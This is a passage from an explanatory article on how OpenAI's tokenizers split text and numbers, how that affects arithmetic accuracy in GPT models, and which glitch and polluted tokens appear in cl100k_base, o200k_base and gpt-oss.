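- *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a language model's activity forms clusters according to the next digit of the answer. Within each cluster, it is further divided by the incoming carry. Errors are most common in the areas between clusters.
- *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studied a transformer trained on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model stored the incoming carry at the space, and the different carry values lay along a ring.
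- *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides five-digit addition into adding two digits, detecting a carry and using it. During training, the model learned each digit of the answer independently.

Circles, rings and digit-specific neurons thus appear in several kinds of model, as do representations of the carry, which GPT-J didn't seem to need for two-digit addition. However, no study has matched individual components across these models, and the ring for carries represents a different quantity from the circles for whole numbers. The solutions are therefore similar in form, but the circuits may differ.

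### Calculation and lookup

Addition with one-token numbers begins with a kind of lookup, because each number's embedding can already hold its size, last digit and other properties. GPT-2 small's accuracies of 54% and 100% show how much this stored information can contribute.

The model then combines the properties of the two numbers rather than looking up a memorized sum. GPT-2 XL solved 99.7% of the sums that Zhou and colleagues had left out of its addition training, and its later layers gradually approached the answer. Each rule that Nikankin and colleagues describe also applies to many sums.

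Zhou and colleagues' test sums used new pairs of the same 261 operands as the training sums. A person who knows written addition can add numbers they have never seen, because the method needs only the ten digits. The one-token experiments can't test this ability because they exclude numbers without their own token. Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, far more than the 10,000 Kantamneni and Tegmark used, and a model can't have a separate embedding for every long number.

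*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests whether small models trained only on two-digit sums generalize to three-digit sums. It first puts two-digit sums into a three-digit layout, then introduces three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, and finally three-digit sums with that carry. The stage at which a model fails shows whether the cause is the unfamiliar layout, the additional digit or the carry. The one-token studies have no comparable test because each number occupies a single position, however many digits it has.

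Developers can also avoid the problem by changing the input. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes FoNE, a method that represents any number with one token and calculates its sine and cosine values directly. The model then obtains the answer's digits from similar values in its output. FoNE, which GPT-2 doesn't use, gives a periodic representation even to numbers that didn't get one from ordinary training.

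The findings about periodic representations probably extend beyond one-token numbers, since similar patterns occur in models that split numbers regularly. The evidence for the complete addition mechanisms described for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is much narrower. None of these experiments tests either model on adding numbers that GPT-2's tokenizer splits unevenly, such as 2249 and 2250, so they can't show whether the vocabulary prevents the model from using the same method on such numbers.

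## What OpenAI's later tokenizers kept and changed

OpenAI reused GPT-2's vocabulary for GPT-3, extended it slightly for models that write code, and then replaced it twice with larger vocabularies. It publishes these tokenizers in its tiktoken software library, whose source code contains each tokenizer's pre-tokenization pattern and a list of the models that use it. The table follows version 0.12.0, which openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* reproduces. Its vocabulary sizes include special tokens, such as the one that separates documents.

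| Tokenizer | Tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| r50k_base | 50,257 | GPT-2, the original GPT-3 models |
| p50k_base | 50,281 | text-davinci-002 and 003, code models such as code-davinci-002 |
| cl100k_base | 100,261 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, text-embedding models |
| o200k_base | 200,000 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 |
| o200k_harmony | 201,088 | gpt-oss |

Tiktoken also has an entry called "gpt2". Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent version of the library, describes it as byte-for-byte identical to r50k_base.

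Models with similar names can use different tokenizers. The original "davinci" uses r50k_base, "text-davinci-002" uses p50k_base, and "davinci-002" uses cl100k_base. Singh and Strouse call p50k_base the tokenizer of GPT-3, but OpenAI's code assigns it only to later models in that family.

Version 0.12.0 of OpenAI's library covers models up to GPT-5. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a later release of the independent version, also lists o200k_base for GPT-5 through GPT-5.6. It doesn't list GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept o200k_base for that model.

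### From an extended vocabulary to a new one

p50k_base keeps GPT-2's tokens and their IDs and adds 24 more. The additions are runs of spaces, for the indentation in program code. A variant called p50k_edit adds three markers for models that fill a gap in the middle of a text. Since text-davinci-003 uses p50k_base, it has the same token for " SolidGoldMagikarp" as GPT-2.

OpenAI learned the merges for cl100k_base from scratch, so ordinary words have different IDs than in GPT-2. Willison (2023), in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, encoded "Here is some text" with cl100k_base, and three of the phrase's four tokens appear under other IDs in Raschka's GPT-2 example.

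| Token | ID in GPT-2's tokenizer | ID in cl100k_base |
|---|---|---|
| " is" | 318 | 374 |
| " some" | 617 | 1063 |
| " text" | 2420 | 1495 |

If OpenAI had extended the old vocabulary, its tokens would have kept their IDs. Their order has also changed, since " text" now has a much lower ID and " some" a higher one. More program code in the sample could explain this, because programmers often use "text" as a name, but three tokens are too few to establish it.

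A string can therefore be in both vocabularies without OpenAI having copied it, as probably happened with " practition". A username becomes a token again only if it is frequent in the new sample.

The new vocabulary may also explain why ChatGPT stopped reacting strangely to Rumbelow and Watkins's tokens in February 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced around that time, uses cl100k_base. If the new vocabulary had no token for " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model would have received the name as several common tokens. OpenAI hasn't said whether this was the cause.

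### The " davidjl" token in GPT-4

GPT-4 still mishandled at least one of the old usernames. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports tests in which Riley Goodside asked GPT-4 to repeat "davidjl". The output was "jndl". When Goodside asked how many letters the username had, the answer was that "jdnl" had four, and when he asked whether "jdl" and "davidjl" were the same, the answer compared "jdl" with "jspb".

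The note lists " davidjl" as a single token with ID 23282. That ID comes from GPT-2's vocabulary, which Willison's search tool uses. GPT-4 uses cl100k_base, for which OpenAI assigned new IDs, so the ID isn't evidence about GPT-4.

GPT-4's answers are better evidence. If cl100k_base split the name into " david" and "jl", for example, GPT-4 would only have to copy two short, familiar pieces, which models do well even when the whole string is nonsense. The failure is much easier to explain if the whole name is a token that rarely appeared in training, so " davidjl" is very probably a single token in cl100k_base too, with a different ID. This is an inference from GPT-4's behaviour, and looking up the string in OpenAI's published cl100k_base vocabulary file would confirm or refute it.

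If the inference is right, the sample for cl100k_base must also have contained the name many times, perhaps again in Reddit's counting threads. Several of GPT-4's wrong answers contain the letters j, d and l, so the model seems to have learned something about the token's spelling.

### Changes to the splitting pattern

r50k_base and p50k_base use a faster version of GPT-2's pre-tokenization pattern that has the same effect. cl100k_base and o200k_base each have a new pattern.

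| Kind of text | r50k_base and p50k_base | cl100k_base | o200k_base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings such as "'s" | own chunk, lower case only | own chunk, upper or lower case | part of the word before |
| Words | optional space, then letters | optional space or symbol, then letters | as in cl100k_base, but with a cut before a capital that follows a small letter |
| Numbers | optional space, then any number of digits | one to three digits, without a space | one to three digits, without a space |
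| Punctuation | optional space, then symbols | the same, with any line breaks that follow | the same, with any line breaks or slashes that follow |

cl100k_base fixes the error that OpenAI had acknowledged in GPT-2's code. "HOW'S" now splits into "HOW" and "'S". In o200k_base, the whole word is one chunk, so BPE can turn a common contraction such as "don't" into a single token.

The new rule for words lets one symbol join the letters after it, as a space already could. In Python code, strings such as ".append" or "(self" can therefore be single tokens, whereas GPT-2's pattern always splits them after the symbol. The rule also fixes the curly apostrophe problem by keeping the apostrophe with the letter after it.

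o200k_base adds a rule that matters for many other writing systems. Unicode classes the vowel signs of Hindi as marks, not as letters, and the older patterns count only letters as parts of a word. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") consists of three letters and three marks in alternation. GPT-2's pattern cuts it into six chunks and the pattern of cl100k_base into four, so no merge could ever have joined the whole word. In o200k_base, marks belong to words, and the same word is one chunk.

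Many of GPT-2's strangest tokens consist of several capitalized words written together, which the pattern of o200k_base splits before the capital letters. It splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into " Solid", "Gold" and "Magikarp", and " TheNitromeFan" into " The", "Nitrome" and "Fan", so neither name can become a single token, however often it occurred in the sample. The same is true of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and most of the other names from program code. Lowercase names, such as " davidjl" and " petertodd", can still become tokens.

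### Numbers in groups of three digits

The limit on digits removes the irregular splits that GPT-2's tokenizer produces. In the pattern, `\p{N}{1,3}` takes up to three digits at a time, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse found that cl100k_base has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. There are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 of these strings, including those that begin with zero. Each chunk of digits is therefore one token, and only the length of a number determines where it splits.

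| Number | GPT-2's tokens | cl100k_base and o200k_base |
|---|---|---|
| 2249 | 2, 249 | 224, 9 |
| 2250 | 22, 50 | 225, 0 |
| 2251 | 225, 1 | 225, 1 |

A space before a number no longer changes the number's tokens, because the pattern makes the space a separate chunk. GPT-2 has two unrelated tokens for "249" and " 249", while the later models use the same "249" token with or without the space. This makes sequences longer. GPT-2 encodes " 2016" as one token, and GPT-4 encodes it as three: the space, "201" and "6".

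Place value still varies, though in a simpler way than before. If a number has n digits, and n is at least 3, the first token counts units of

10ⁿ⁻³

The token "225" stands for 225 tens in 2250 and for 225 hundreds in 22500. If the tokenizer grouped digits from the right, as people do when they write 22,500, the last token would always stand for ones, the token before it for thousands, and the token before that for millions.

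OpenAI hasn't explained why it chose three digits. Singh and Strouse suspect the reason was compression. A nine-digit number takes three tokens instead of the nine it would take with single-digit tokens, so the same number of training tokens covers more numerical text.

### Addition with groups from the left and from the right

Singh and Strouse tested whether grouping digits from the left or from the right affects how well OpenAI's models add. Because they couldn't change the tokenizer, they added commas to the numbers in the input. No token in the vocabulary combines digits with commas, so writing 8,302,080 instead of 8302080 makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right.

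They used numbers of seven to nine digits, each of which takes three tokens. The main test had 90 problems, ten for each combination of lengths. Before each problem, the prompt showed up to eight solved examples in the same format, and the model answered at temperature 0. With eight examples, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored as follows.

| Model | Without commas (from the left) | With commas (from the right) |
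|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

For GPT-4, the difference amounts to 13 of the 90 problems.

#### A worked sum

The problem 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows where the two groupings differ.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| From the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

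With groups from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same position:

80 + 456 = 536

302 + 529 = 831

8 + 3 = 11

With groups from the left, the same method gives the right digits in the wrong groups:

0 + 6 = 6

208 + 945 = 1,153, which leaves 153 and carries 1

830 + 352 + 1 = 1,183

The results are 1183, 153 and 6, which join to make 11831536. This answer has one more digit than the numbers in the problem, so the tokenizer splits it into 118, 315 and 36. The model has to move the last digit of 1183 to the front of the second token, and the last digit of 153 to the front of the third. If the first number were 4302080, the answer would be 7831536, and its tokens 783, 153 and 6 would match the sums without moving any digits.

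#### The fourth digit

Singh and Strouse then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems. In 900 of them, the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers, and in the other 400 it had one more. Without commas, GPT-3.5 missed 56 of the 900 problems and 367 of the 400. With commas, it missed 25 of the 1,300.

In the 400 problems with longer answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, apart from a few answers of the wrong length or form. The wrong digit was often far from the correct one. In the worked sum, the fourth digit is the 3 that has to move from the end of 1183 to the next token. GPT-3.5 seems to write the first token correctly and then lose the digit left over from it. Singh and Strouse attribute the errors to the mismatch between the problem's tokens and the answer's, but they don't identify the mechanism inside the model.

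A difference in length between the two numbers being added seems to matter much less. In 600 of the 900 problems with answers of matching length, one number was longer than the other, so their tokens had different place values. Even if all 56 errors occurred in these 600 problems, GPT-3.5 solved more than 90% of them. The model could evidently add numbers whose tokens didn't line up, provided the answer's tokens lined up with those of the longer number.

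The number of carries made no clear difference either. Nearly all the remaining errors, with or without commas, were off by one in the last digit of a token. A carry from the next token changes that digit, so the errors probably come from carries between tokens.

#### Other explanations for the effect

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and number signs worked about as well as commas, although few people write numbers like 8#302#080. This suggests that commas helped by grouping the digits, and not just because people usually write long numbers with commas and GPT-3.5 may have seen more sums in that form.

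The commas also add tokens, which give the model more computation before it has to answer. To test whether this explained the improvement, Singh and Strouse put separators into numbers grouped from the left, as in 830,208,0. This gave the same number of tokens but didn't improve the results and often made them worse, partly because the model sometimes added zeros to complete the last group. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help either. The improvement therefore most likely comes from the direction of the grouping.

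GPT-3.5 could also regroup the numbers itself. When the examples in the prompt repeated the problem with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Asking for commas only in the answer helped much less. Apparently the problem itself has to be written out with commas, and the model doesn't make this conversion internally.

Two later versions of GPT-3.5 showed the effect just as strongly. It was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse think that larger models are better at overcoming the tokenizer's grouping, and assume that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, so the trend could have other causes.

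o200k_base still groups digits from the left. The results from 2023 don't show how accurately GPT-5 adds, but it receives long numbers in the same pieces. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could also regroup the digits as GPT-3.5 did in the repetition test.

#### Comparing digit schemes in training

The comma experiment compares two inputs to one trained model, so it can't show whether a model trained with other number tokens would be better at arithmetic. To test that, Singh and Strouse propose training the same model on the same text with different ways of splitting numbers, such as into single digits or groups of three.

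Comparing a model that uses single digits with one that uses three-digit groups would be complicated by the fact that single digits turn the same text into more tokens. If both models train on an equal number of tokens, the one with three-digit groups trains on more text. If both train on the same text, the one with single digits uses more computation.

Fu and colleagues' comparison of one-token and multi-token answers partly addresses this, but it concerns how models trained only on addition represent numbers, so it doesn't settle which scheme works best in a general language model.

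### Program code among cl100k_base's anomalous tokens

A new vocabulary removes old glitch tokens but can introduce others if the text sample used to build it again differs from the model's training data. The anomalous tokens found in cl100k_base include " ForCanBeConverted" and "$PostalCodesNL". Both look like names from program code. In PHP, a language for building websites, variable names begin with a dollar sign, and "NL" is the usual abbreviation for the Netherlands.

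The splitting pattern of cl100k_base lets a symbol join the following word, which helped make the token "$PostalCodesNL" possible. GPT-2's pattern separates the dollar sign from the letters, so the string could never have become one token there. o200k_base has a rule for capital letters that splits the same string into "$Postal", "Codes" and "NL", and splits " ForCanBeConverted" into four words. The rule therefore prevents both strings, as well as " SolidGoldMagikarp", from being single tokens.

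OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4's training data or weights, so outsiders don't know how rare these two tokens were in the data and can't rank the model's tokens by their embeddings. They can only test the model's behaviour, which is weaker evidence of under-training.

### Chinese advertising phrases in o200k_base

o200k_base has almost twice as many tokens as cl100k_base, and many of the new ones belong to languages other than English. A comment in OpenAI's own code criticizes the result. Its writer thinks that OpenAI could have distributed the tokens more efficiently across languages.

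One reason for such criticism is the Chinese part of the vocabulary. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined its more than 1,600 tokens with at least three Chinese characters. A panel of six experts classed 773 of them (46.6%) as "polluted", the paper's term for tokens that are undesirable, uncommon or useless in ordinary Chinese.

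| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Other anomalous phrases | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial game servers | 14 | 0.8% |

One of the gambling tokens means "win the lottery every day". Other tokens are harder to recognize, such as the one for "green grass", which a web search shows is also the name of a pornographic app. The definition is broad, since it includes phrases such as "free video" and "watch online" that also occur on legitimate sites. But gambling and adult content alone make up about 41% of the long tokens.

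Chinese is usually written without spaces, which probably contributed to the problem. The pattern keeps a run of Chinese characters together as one chunk, so BPE can merge a whole advertising slogan into one token. Spaces would split a similar English slogan into separate words.

#### Repeating and explaining the phrases

Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to repeat and explain both polluted and ordinary Chinese tokens. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the explanations. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models.

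| Model | Ordinary tokens repeated | Polluted tokens repeated | Ordinary tokens explained | Polluted tokens explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.1% | 60.3% | 81.8% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo uses cl100k_base, which has none of the polluted tokens, so it receives the same phrases in smaller pieces. It repeats all of them, while the models that receive each phrase as one token fail on almost half. The models also differ in training, so this isn't a perfect test of the tokenizer, but it agrees with the results for nonsense strings in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The tokenizer accounts for less of the difficulty in the second task, because GPT-4 Turbo also had more trouble explaining the polluted phrases. Some of them must be obscure however they are split.

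The panel judged the tokens by their meaning, not by how the model handled them, so a polluted token is not necessarily a glitch token. The newer models still repeated about half of the polluted tokens correctly.

When the models failed, they often produced other polluted phrases. Zhang and colleagues think the phrases appeared next to one another in the first stage of training but were absent from the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions. To support this, they found a news page in mC4, a public collection of web text, that has advertising at its beginning and end and contains the name of one gambling game 67 times. The page makes the explanation plausible, but it isn't from GPT-4o's training data.

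#### From token IDs to training data

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese data was polluted. They used Zipf's law, according to which a word's frequency f is roughly inversely proportional to its rank r in a list ordered by frequency:

f ≈ C / r, or log f ≈ log C − log r

C is a constant that depends on the text. If token IDs followed this law exactly, a token with ID 100,000 would occur a hundredth as often as one with ID 1,000. Real token frequencies scatter widely around the predicted values. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained tokenizers on public datasets, counted their tokens, and fitted an upper limit, a lower limit and a median to the results.

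They applied the fit to the name of a Japanese adult film actress, which is token 185,946 in o200k_base. Three shorter parts of the name are also tokens, as expected, because BPE keeps the fragments it merges into longer tokens. They estimate that web pages related to her make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

The vocabulary is good evidence that such phrases were frequent in the tokenizer's sample, because BPE had no other reason to create the tokens. The figure of 0.5% is much less secure:

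- A token's ID depends on the tokenizer's sample, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on different or more thoroughly filtered text. GPT-2's vocabulary shows how far the two can differ.
- The ID reflects how often a phrase occurred, not how many pages contained it. If a page repeats a phrase 67 times, as in the mC4 example, a few pages can have the same effect as many.
- Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the estimate with the real data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They could only check their method on public datasets.

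The phrases also don't prove that OpenAI collected text from gambling or adult sites. They could have come from advertising on ordinary pages, or from the lists of blocked sites and phrases that programmers share on GitHub.

cl100k_base has no polluted tokens, which may mean that its sample was clean, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The same phrases could also have been in the sample without being frequent enough to become tokens, because a vocabulary half the size of o200k_base's has less room for long Chinese phrases of any kind.

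### Row lengths in gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which made it possible to examine the embeddings of a model that uses o200k_base's ordinary tokens. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, the models' tokenizer, o200k_harmony, extends o200k_base with tokens for a chat format and has 201,088 tokens in total. The two tokenizers have the same splitting pattern and the same 199,998 ordinary tokens, and differ only in their special tokens. Those in o200k_harmony include markers for the start and end of a message, and 1,081 entries that OpenAI reserved without giving them a purpose.

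*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* measures the length of each row in the embedding matrix and reports a separate group of about 936 very short rows, with lengths of around 2. These rows belong to reserved entries and a few single bytes, and the analysis concludes that these tokens probably never occurred in training.

This conclusion is well supported because the reserved entries had no text to represent. One of the bytes, 0xF5, never occurs in valid UTF-8. Another, 0xC4, occurs as the first byte of letters such as "č" and "ę". But if each of these letters has its own token, BPE always joins 0xC4 to the next byte, and the model never receives it alone. 0xC4 would then be a one-byte leftover fragment.

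The reason the rows are short is less certain. Weight decay may have shrunk them, as the analysis suggests, but many developers exempt embeddings from weight decay. If OpenAI did so too, the rows may have kept their small starting values. Either explanation is compatible with a lack of training.

The group of 936 also doesn't include all 1,081 reserved entries. OpenAI may have used some of the others in training without documenting it, or their rows may be longer for another reason. A short row is thus a good sign that a gpt-oss token was unused, but a longer row doesn't prove that the token was used.

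The analysis then used gpt-oss to look for glitch tokens in GPT-5, which has the same ordinary tokens. One candidate was "ауааԥсыра", a Cyrillic string that appears to be the Abkhaz word for "population". When prompted to repeat it, GPT-5 output a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. If both translations are right, GPT-5 had learned roughly what the token means but couldn't reproduce it.

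This example shows that gpt-oss can be used to find tokens that fail in GPT-5, but not that the two models were trained on the same text. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training data for gpt-oss as mostly English, with a focus on science, technology and programming. Because the vocabulary includes many tokens from other languages, gpt-oss may have many under-trained tokens that appeared more often in GPT-5's training data. Each candidate therefore needs a separate test in GPT-5.
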